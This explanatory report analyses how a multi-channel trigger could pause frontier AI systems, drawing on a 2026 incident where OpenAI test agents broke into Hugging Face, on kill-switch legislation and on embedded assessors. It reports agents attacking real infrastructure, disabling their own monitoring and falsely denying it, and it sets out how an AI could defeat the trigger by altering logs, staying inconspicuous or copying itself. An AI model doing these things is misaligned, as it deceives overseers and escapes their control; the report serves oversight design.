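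Hugging Face could not have voted to pause OpenAI's models, because it did not know whose models had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous system running on an unknown model. In a reactor, nobody has to work out which reactor a pressure reading comes from. For an AI pause trigger, a victim's report would count as a vote only after someone had matched it to a developer. In this case, the match came a week after the attack ended and depended on the stolen credentials and on traces of OpenAI's network in Hugging Face's records.

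According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the company gave them too low a priority and did not connect them while the attack was under way. Most of the activity took place over a weekend. A language model that sorts the company's alerts eventually connected them, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

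Its staff then found another weakness that would affect a trigger built on language models. They asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. They switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run themselves. If several channels in a pause trigger used commercial models, one batch of suspicious material could cause them all to refuse, so the designer would have to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a vote.

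### Protections switched off for a test

Reactor technicians normally test one channel at a time, but OpenAI ran ExploitGym with several protections off at once to measure what the models could do without them. These were the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks, the usual ChatGPT instructions, and an automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions. In later trials, ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

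OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, but they did not cover these tests. The reasoning contained strong evidence of the attack, with some agents writing that the others were attacking real infrastructure and that they themselves should not take part. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring using what it knows about the incident.

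Some warning signs were measurable, so OpenAI could have given them setpoints. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents most involved had also used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning. A high reading could have counted as one vote or prompted staff to look more closely, though it would not have shown that an agent was attacking anyone.

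OpenAI's restart on 7 July resembles Salem's on 23 February 1983. In both cases, staff repaired the faults they could see and resumed work without understanding the larger problem. OpenAI had blocked the route that agents had used to take over the store, replaced credentials and limited what agents could request. Within about a day, agents found another way to the internet.

OpenAI was more cautious after July. It paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its premises examining what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their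 work. Such a review comes too late to trigger a pause, but it could help people decide when to end one.

### Other incidents, and a 30-minute rule

In one of the year's other incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Victims can't serve as an independent channel if they don't know they have been affected.

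In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. If a pause trigger treats no signal from a monitor as normal, an agent can prevent a pause by switching the monitor off. A fail-safe trigger would count the missing signal as a vote to pause.

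In another case, on 29 July, an outside tester called Irregular told OpenAI that a mistake in one of its test environments had given OpenAI's models internet access. The models were attacking a target they treated as fictional, but its name happened to match a real web address.

Under a rule OpenAI introduced in response to the July attack, its monitors page researchers and security engineers when they raise one of the most severe alerts. The staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A single alert is therefore enough to cause a pause, even if staff are unsure whether it is real. This suits an internal test, because a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to reverse.

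On 27 June, staff had an explanation for the alert and saw no need to stop. The new rule would have let them continue only if the alert was a false positive. It was not, because the agents were doing what the tool had detected. Staff in a hurry might still treat an alert they can explain as a false positive, so the rule needs to define the term.

Agents can also take many actions within the 30 minutes. On 11 July, the busiest day at Hugging Face, they took 7,677 recorded actions, an average of about 160 every half hour. If nobody answers the page, the activity may continue unless an automatic system takes over when the time runs out. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

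### The AI Kill Switch Act as trigger logic

Congressman Ted Lieu and his colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would leave the decision to a government official. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), defines four kinds of "covered incident":

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
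- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Any one of the four is enough, much as either high pressure or a low water level can trip a reactor. Unlike in a reactor, no set of independent channels checks whether an incident has happened. The secretary of homeland security decides, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The secretary must first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither has a vote, so the homeland security secretary can issue or refuse an order even if both disagree.

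An attacker on this voting system would need to control only one office to force or block a shutdown. The evidence may also come only from the company, which has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The secretary can use information from victims or other agencies and can subpoena documents, but must first have a reason to look.

The secretary can issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", whereas a reactor's setpoint triggers a shutdown before conditions become dangerous. An order based on the deaths and economic damage in the second category would come too late to prevent that harm, although it could prevent more. The other three categories require no injury or financial loss, so they could serve as early warnings. For example, an AI system may be caught hiding its actions from a monitor before it has hurt anyone.

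Under the bill, the department must also consider making companies prepare milder measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving its users to an earlier version. A company could therefore have to prepare for a partial pause before any incident, even though the government could not order one until afterwards. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

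An appeal does not suspend the secretary's order. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI system could lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

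The design resembles a provisional pause only in that the system stays off while people dispute the order. This prevents a company from using an appeal to keep a dangerous system running, but a mistaken order could last for days, even if hospitals or utilities depend on the system. The bill requires action proportionate to the incident, so the secretary can choose a smaller measure, but it does not require a second person to agree before a full shutdown.

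The bill has no restart rule. It does not say what evidence would end an order, who must review that evidence, or when the order expires. Salem's owner at least knew that it had to satisfy the NRC, which had set out what it wanted done. The bill does require the company to preserve the model and its records, which would help investigators, and the department to verify that the company has obeyed.

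The bill answers the three questions that Frazier complained nobody had settled. The secretary issues the order, it can cover anything from one account to the whole system, and four kinds of incident can justify it. The last answer is the least precise, because people could disagree about whether a system pursued an unintended goal.

### Whether the July attack would count

The bill covers only incidents that take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the July attack began inside such a test, so the bill might not cover the event that drew so much attention to it.

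The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, so the incident arguably moved outside the test as soon as the agents reached them. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks.

The same uncertainty affects the fourth category. The agents pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to pass the test, but in ways the company did not intend. Some also abandoned their own tasks to help the group, which looks more like an unintended goal.

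The bill also applies only to companies that offer a covered system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and OpenAI had not released the research model that led the attack. The department could try to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, but that model did less of the damage.

The text's drafting date is 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the intruders and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part. The sponsors therefore probably settled these definitions before they knew about the incident.

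A good reason to exclude testing is that companies might do less of it if a government order could follow whenever testers got a system to resist shutdown or hide its actions. Testers try to provoke this behavior so that developers can fix it. But a system may also have the fewest protections during a test, as it did in July. The bill could exclude whatever happens inside the test environment and still cover any effect on outside systems.

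Even if the July attack had counted, the reporting deadline would probably not have helped. If OpenAI had recognised an incident on 27 June, its report would have been due by 12 July, a day after the break-in. If it had recognised one only on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack, the report would have been due by 4 August, but OpenAI went public on 21 July.

The October cases would better fit the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which specifically includes altering safety restrictions without permission and subverting a monitoring mechanism. If the agents were doing ordinary work on a system that OpenAI also sold, either case might justify an order. The secretary would then decide whether weakening a monitor deserves a shutdown or a smaller response.

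The bill, H.R. 9917, was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu has said it is necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Lieu will have more influence by then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post.

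### California's proposal

On 18 November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that four outside experts helped to develop. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its main proposals would require companies to prepare a way to shut down their models, have someone verify it, and submit to independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

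The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This makes the state a backup, like a reactor operator who acts when the automatic system fails. But the state has to wait for the company to refuse, so a company might delay it by answering slowly or promising a fix that does not work. A deadline for action would solve this, much as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for its own staff.

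The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If OpenAI had reported its 27 June alert under that rule, the state would have heard by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The shorter deadline would have helped only if OpenAI's on-call staff had recognised the alert as reportable, and they might not have.

Independent testing throughout training and development could also have covered the research model in the July attack, even though OpenAI never planned to release it. But the testers must be independent in practice. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies to keep working with them. The report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. In a voting system, a channel that depends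 on the goodwill of the company it monitors is more likely to miss a real emergency.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. The Santa Monica Daily Press commentary *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* argued in October 2026, before the report appeared, that the state would need more than a kill switch. The report's emphasis on testing and audits is consistent with that view, since a shutdown power is of little use if nobody notices the emergency.

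These are still only recommendations. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, but Congress could limit what California may do. The original version of a competing federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding requirements on audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, though its text had not appeared by late November.

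### Automatic halts and permission messages

Other proposals rely less on a government official. Some researchers suggest automatic circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. This is closer to a reactor trip, because the halt follows without anyone's approval once a measurement crosses a limit. It works best for things a market can measure, such as the number or value of transactions, so agents that trade normally while breaking into another company might never trigger it.

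Developers could also let their employees start a pause. This would have given the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in late May a way to act on what it saw. But if one employee can stop all work, a mistake or a grudge can cause an expensive pause. Requiring two people from different teams would reduce that risk, but the second person might know nothing about the problem or rely entirely on the first person's account.

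Under other proposals, governments would prepare to shut down many AI systems at once in an emergency. In addition to a switch at each developer, this would require officials to know where the relevant computers are and be able to reach their operators quickly.

A chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving a permission message would come closest to a reactor's fail-safe design. An attacker could stop such chips by blocking the messages. But an attacker who wanted to keep them running through a real emergency would have to forge a message, steal the signing key, or alter the chip. Whoever issues the messages would also have great power over the chips' owners.

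| Rule | Signal | Votes needed | Human role | If the signal is lost | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A severe alert from its monitors | One | Staff must pause unless they can show that the alert is false | No rule given | Designated staff approve it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Any one of four kinds of incident that has already happened | One official's decision | The official must approve before any shutdown | No order | No rule given |
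| California's proposal | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | The state's decision | The state acts as a backup to the company | No rule in the governor's summary | No rule in the governor's summary |
| Permission-message chip | The message stops arriving | Depends on who must sign the message | None once the messages stop | The chip stops | A new valid message |

None of these rules, as described, specifies M-out-of-N voting, but the permission-message chip could include it fairly easily. If four organisations held separate keys and the chip ran only while at least three of them signed each message, any two could stop it by withholding their signatures. This would be a two-out-of-four vote to pause. One organisation's broken connection would not cause a pause, and an attacker acting alone would need three keys to keep the chip running.

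The Kill Switch Act could also be changed to give each of its three officials a vote and require two votes to order a shutdown. That would prevent one secretary from acting alone, but it would add little independence, because the president can dismiss all three and they might rely on the same report from the same company. A second vote would be more useful if it came from a body with its own evidence, such as an independent auditor or a cloud provider that can see the network traffic.

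## A two-out-of-four trigger for pausing AI, worked through

Four organisations could each hold evidence about one AI developer: the developer itself, the company that runs its data centres, a national cyber agency that collects reports from outside victims, and an independent assessor working in the developer's offices. In this design, each is a channel that sends a yes or no to a counter outside the developer's control. Two yes votes on the same day pause the developer's most capable models. The pause suspends the agents' credentials and their access to outside networks, and preserves the models and their records. The alarm and detection rates below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for such a system.

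### The four channels

| Channel | Evidence | Likely time to a vote | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's monitoring | Agents' commands, written reasoning and use of credentials | Seconds to minutes | Its logs, which the assessor also reads |
| Cloud operator | Power use, outgoing traffic, new machines and accounts | Minutes to hours | Hardware that the developer's monitors may run on |
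| Outside victims, through a national cyber agency | Break-ins and damage | Hours to months | Little, unless victims analyse the evidence with the developer's models |
| Embedded assessor | Training and monitoring records, conversations with staff | Hours for an obvious alarm, weeks for a study | The developer's logs, offices and permission to be there |

The developer's monitoring is the fastest and most detailed channel, but also the easiest for an AI system to reach. Any alert in the most severe class should automatically trigger this channel's vote to pause. Otherwise staff can explain an alert correctly and still let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

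A cloud operator does not normally read what an agent writes, and an agent can do harm without using much power. Outgoing traffic to unfamiliar servers is better evidence than power use. Some developers run their own data centres, so they have no separate operator to vote. A network carrier could vote instead, but it would have less evidence.

Reports from victims are the hardest evidence for the developer or its AI to suppress, but they are slow, and someone must match each report to a developer before it can count. In July, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A cyber agency could speed up the matching by keeping a list of every large developer's network addresses and checking it against the traces an intruder leaves.

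Passing the warning on can be quick. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system would not help with an attack that the victim has not noticed, like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

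### What the embedded assessors of 2026 can do

The assessor's channel is new. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Evaluators should not, for example, hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

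The first large result appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. It states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks.

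Eleven weeks would be far too slow in an emergency, but this was a research project, and an assessor who sees an agent switching off a monitor could raise the alarm the same day. The redactions also matter less for a trigger, because a report has to show its evidence to persuade readers, while a yes-or-no vote reveals no trade secrets.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

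- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its task as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will have the monitoring records for that run.
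- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, starting in early December.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether they may see more than the agreement covers, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, and it can bring a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

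Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers agreed.

The Anthropic arrangement has critics too. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged part of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with four developers, says that METR's need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR had also let any company leave the pilot without public notice.

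These are good reasons not to rely on an assessor alone. In a four-channel system, though, an assessor can be an incomplete check on the developer as long as it notices some emergencies that the other channels miss, or notices that another channel has stopped working. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example of the latter, which is checking whether a company's monitors cover everything it is running. In July, OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not cover the test in which the trouble began.

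Transluce's published terms don't let it stop a model. The two companies announced mainly access and a right to publish, so a pause trigger would need a further agreement that counts an assessor's finding as a vote. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

### False pauses and missed emergencies

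Suppose each channel falsely votes to pause on 1% of days and catches 70% of real emergencies, and the channels' errors are independent. We can then use the earlier voting formulas to calculate the false-alarm and detection rates for the whole trigger.

If each of the four channels is wrong 1% of the time, a two-out-of-four vote has a 0.0592% chance of causing a false pause on a given day. That makes 0.22 false pauses a year, or one every four or five years.

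The trigger misses an emergency if no channel votes (probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%) or if only one does (probability 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³, or 7.6%). It therefore catches about 92% of emergencies.

The last two columns apply the beta-factor model to the channels' false alarms.

| Votes needed | Emergencies caught | False pauses a year, none shared | 5% shared | 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 99% | 14 | 14 | 11 |
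| Two of four | 92% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Three of four | 65% | 0.0014 | 0.18 | 1.1 |

If one vote were enough to trigger a pause, the developer would have more than one false pause a month and would soon look for ways around the trigger. If three were required, the trigger would miss a third of emergencies. Requiring two is the best compromise here, mainly because the channels are poor detectors. If each channel caught 95% of emergencies, a three-vote rule would catch 98.6% and would probably be the best choice.

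Requiring a third vote helps little when alarms are shared. If 30% of alarms are shared, going from two votes to three reduces false pauses only from 1.2 a year to 1.1, and it still lowers detection by 27 percentage points. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) attaches the same condition to its proposal for protecting markets of AI agents with several layers of safeguards, which is robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

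For these four channels, 5% is probably optimistic. A single authorised security exercise could set off the developer's monitors, send unusual traffic through the cloud operator's network, alarm the target's owner and worry the assessor, all in one afternoon. The developer could register such exercises with the counter in advance. But the agents in July did their damage during a security test, the kind of work that would be registered, so registration should at most reduce the response, not cancel the votes.

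Missed emergencies can have a shared cause too. If 30% of misses affect all four channels, the two-vote trigger catches about 88% of emergencies. If half do, it catches 84%. Shared causes reduce detection less than they increase false pauses because the channels already miss so many emergencies independently.

Real channels would not be equally good. Suppose their rates are as follows:

| Channel | Days with a false vote | Emergencies caught |
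|---|---|---|
| Developer's monitoring | 3% | 80% |
| Cloud operator | 0.5% | 40% |
| Outside victims | 1% | 60% |
| Embedded assessor | 0.2% | 50% |

Two-out-of-four voting would still give about 0.21 false pauses a year, almost the same as before, but it would catch only 80% of emergencies. Raising the cloud operator's detection rate from 40% to 70% would increase this to 88%. A developer with excellent monitoring still needs partners with decent monitoring, because a pause takes two votes.

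How much people should trust that a pause is justified depends on how common emergencies are. If one occurs every ten years, the original two-vote trigger produces 0.09 correct pauses a year and 0.22 false ones, so 30% of its pauses are correct. If 30% of false alarms are shared, that figure falls to 7%. Those odds are good enough for a pause, because people can lift it the next morning, but they would be far too low for launching a missile.

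### How long a vote should last

The 92% assumes that the channels' votes arrive on the same day. If the assessor is too slow, the other three work as a two-out-of-three system and catch 78%. If reports from victims are also late, only the developer and the cloud operator remain. Both then have to vote, and the trigger catches 49%.

Letting votes last longer solves this but causes more false pauses. Suppose the counter adds up votes over each calendar week. Each channel then has a 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, chance of casting at least one false vote in a given week, and in 2.5% of weeks two or more of the four channels do so. That makes about 1.3 false pauses a year, six times as many as with daily counting.

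If votes are grouped by calendar week, an alarm on Sunday and another on Monday would not count together. Counting any two votes less than a week apart fixes this, but raises false pauses to a little over two a year. Even that window might be too short, because the July warnings came at least eight days apart.

Keeping a vote active until someone explains it is a better rule than any fixed period. Staff would clear most false votes within hours, after finding a broken sensor or a legitimate job, so the false pause rate would stay near the daily figure. An unexplained vote would stay active for weeks if necessary, so it could still combine with a late report from a victim. Whoever clears a vote should have to show that the alarm was false, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

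### Who would force a pause, and who would block one

Under the forcing and blocking rule from the Triton case, an attacker must control two channels of a two-out-of-four trigger to force a pause and three to block a pause.

| Who | Aim | Channels within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A rival firm | Force | Outside reports, and the cloud operator if ordinary customers' traffic can alarm it |
| A hostile state | Force | The same two, and perhaps the developer's monitoring through a break-in |
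| The developer's own government | Force | The cyber agency, and the cloud operator through legal pressure |
| The developer | Block | Its own monitoring, the assessor's access, and perhaps the cloud operator as a large customer |
| The AI system | Block | The logs that both the monitoring and the assessor use, and the cloud operator's readings if it behaves inconspicuously |

A rival firm has a motive to trigger a pause, because every hour of a competitor's pause may bring it customers. It could rent access to the competitor's agents, direct them at a server it secretly owns, and then complain as the victim. If the traffic also alarmed the cloud operator, this one scheme would produce both votes. Counting outside reports only when they come from two unrelated victims would make the scheme harder, but it would also delay a justified pause whenever there is only one victim, as in July.

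The rival may not need a second channel. The other three channels together produce a false vote on 3% of days, so a rival who can see those votes and file a convincing report at will could trigger a pause about every five weeks. The counter should therefore keep votes secret until there are enough for a pause.

A government can act more openly. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), officials pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. Whichever side was right, a single office was able to cause a worldwide withdrawal that did not fully end until 1 July. Under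 a two-vote rule that office would have needed another voter's agreement, though a government with power over the cloud operator might be able to compel the operator to agree.

A developer might want to block a pause just before a product launch or while raising money. It controls its own monitoring and can restrict the assessor. Each channel it silences makes the trigger weaker:

| Channels silenced | Emergencies caught |
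|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| One | 78% |
| Two | 49% |
| Three | None |

So the developer can halve the trigger's value without approaching anyone outside its building. To block every pause, it must also keep a third channel from voting for one. A cloud operator might be slow to vote against a developer that it partly owns or earns a great deal from.

Fail-safe design partly answers Gyges' complaint that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. If the assessor had to send a signed "no alarm" message every day, cutting off its access would stop the messages, and the counter would treat a missing message as a vote to pause. All four channels could work this way, but a broken connection would then also count as a vote. If this doubled each channel's false votes to 2% of days, false pauses would rise from 0.22 to 0.85 a year. Giving each channel a spare connection could limit the increase.

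An AI system would have to block the trigger differently, since it has no contracts to threaten anyone with. It could alter the logs, which would mislead both the monitoring and the assessor, and then keep its traffic and power use normal. Together, these steps would defeat three of the four channels with only one break-in. The assessor's tools might add another weakness. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which are units of use of its models, and that METR mostly used them for data analysis. That is harmless in a study of research speed, but in an alarm channel it could mean that a suspect model helps analyze the evidence against itself.

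The assessor should therefore get some of its data directly from the cloud operator, in a form the AI cannot rewrite, and analyse that data with another company's model. The earlier findings on correlated errors suggest that changing companies helps only a little, so people should also read a sample of the data.

A fifth channel, such as a second network carrier, would allow a three-out-of-five rule. An attacker would then need three channels to force a pause or to block one. With the same error rates, the trigger would pause falsely about once in 280 years and catch 84% of emergencies. A designer who worries more about rivals than about missed emergencies might prefer this rule.

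### Backup, confirmation or a provisional pause

People could back up the trigger, confirm its pauses, or review them afterwards. To compare these roles, suppose that people approve 90% of real alarms and 20% of false ones, however many votes the alarm has. In the backup role, they look at alarms that get only one vote and may order a pause.

| Human role | False pauses a year | Emergencies caught | Delay |
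|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 92% | None after the second vote |
| Backup | 3.0 | 98% | None with two votes, but people need time to decide on one |
| Confirmation | 0.04 | 82% | The time people take to approve |
| Provisional pause | 0.22 begin, 0.04 continue | 92% at first, 82% after review | None after the second vote |

Backup catches the most emergencies because people can catch nine in ten of those that only one channel detected. It also causes by far the most false pauses, because single false votes occur about 14 times a year and people wrongly act on a fifth of them.

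The figures assume that people check each alarm and act on it, which is not certain. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, although there was a marked stop button beside them that anyone could press, and he later died. A company would do better to name one person per shift to decide how to respond to alarms.

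Requiring a person to confirm each alarm reduces false pauses to about one every 23 years, but people reject a tenth of the real alarms, and the agents keep running while they decide. If an alarm came at midnight and the right person answered at six, agents working at the pace of the July attack's busiest day would take about 1,900 more actions in the meantime.

A second channel is also a better filter than a person, at least with these numbers. A trigger that needed only one vote and a person's approval would cause 2.9 false pauses a year and catch 89% of emergencies, which is worse on both counts than requiring two votes and no person. This is because a channel is 70 times as likely to vote for a pause in an emergency as on a normal day (70% against 1%), whereas the person is only 4.5 times as likely to approve a real alarm as a false one.

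With a provisional pause, people make the same mistakes as with confirmation, but while the agents are stopped. This is the best of the three options for anything that can restart easily. Its weakness is that people lift the pause too soon in 10% of real emergencies. Requiring two people to agree before lifting it would reduce that to 1% if they judged independently, so 91% of emergencies would stay paused after review, but 36% of false pauses would continue instead of 20%.

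The reviewers would also need a written standard for restarting. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. After the June order, access returned in stages, once Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. A trigger could set out such stages in advance.

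### From throttling to a full halt

A trigger that answers every alarm with either nothing or a complete pause wastes information. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an AI project set its thresholds for reporting a dangerous capability well below those for stopping work, which leaves time to investigate. A four-channel trigger could likewise match the response to the number of votes. The last column below assumes one emergency every ten years and independent errors.

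| Votes | Response | False occasions a year | Share of emergencies that end with this many votes | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Slow down the agents involved and cut their outside connections for an hour | 14 | 8% | 0.05% |
| Two | Suspend all agents running on the model, provisionally | 0.21 | 26% | 11% |
| Three | Withdraw the model from everyone except registered essential users | 0.0014 | 41% | 97% |
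| Four | Shut down every known copy | Almost none | 24% | Over 99.9% |

A single vote is nearly always a false alarm, but slowing work for fourteen hours a year is a small loss. Under the missile warning section's rule for weighing errors, acting on two votes makes sense if failing to pause in an emergency is more than about eight times as bad as pausing needlessly. Few people would dispute that it is that much worse when the pause lasts a day.

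In a real emergency the votes would probably arrive one by one, so the response would grow with the evidence. The early steps might limit the damage before the slower channels vote. If throttling keeps agents off outside networks for an hour, the developer's monitoring alone could have interrupted the July attack for that hour.

Shared false alarms break the progression in the table. If 30% of false alarms are common to all four channels, four false votes occur together about once a year. Four real votes occur together only about once in 40 years, so a unanimous vote would indicate a real problem only 2% of the time, much less often than a vote of three. The beta-factor model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every channel. The developer should still look for a shared cause when all four channels sound at once. The two-vote pause can keep the agents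 stopped in the meantime, so the developer need not rush.

A graded response may also alert the AI system. If the system notices that it is running more slowly, it may infer that someone has raised an alarm, and it could hide evidence or start copies elsewhere before the second vote. The first step should therefore preserve the records and block outgoing connections before it slows anything down.

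### Where the reactor analogy fails

Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a reactor's pipes or valves might fail and set the trip below it. The setpoints for an AI pause can't be chosen this way, because no comparable calculation shows when an AI agent becomes dangerous. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse found that developers' thresholds were often poorly defined. Only xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and it had not decided what scores would trigger a response.

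A designer can partly avoid the problem by having channels vote on events instead of degrees of danger. Whether an agent has used a credential it was never given is as clear as whether a pump's breaker is open. The designer could initially set the remaining thresholds to give a tolerable rate of false votes, such as the 1% of days used here, and tighten them with experience. This makes the trigger workable but doesn't show that it would act early enough. Gradual dangers are harder still, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that a network of agents might become highly capable through a continuous process, with no clear moment at which it crosses a threshold. They suggest monitoring trends as well, so a channel could also vote when a measurement rises unusually fast.

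A year of ordinary operation would give a fair idea of the false alarm rate, since each channel should produce three or four false votes. The 70% detection rate is much harder to check because there are few real emergencies to calibrate on. If a developer staged 20 emergencies and a channel caught 14, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 46% to 88%. If all four channels had the same true rate, somewhere in that range, the trigger could catch anywhere from 62% to 99% of emergencies.

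More drills would narrow the range, and METR's planned stress test of OpenAI's monitors is a step in that direction. Reactor engineers also had few real failures to count, but they could test thousands of identical parts. Drills for AI would leave out emergencies nobody had imagined. Records of past incidents are not yet a good supplement to drills. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed involved no stop at all, so the records give little information about how well a stop works. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents, and they may share some mistakes.

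Unlike the water in a reactor plant, an AI system might find out which actions cause a vote and avoid them. It may also behave well because it recognises a drill, which would make the 70% too high. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR judged that agents inside four leading developers in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not have made one highly robust, but expected this to change substantially within months.

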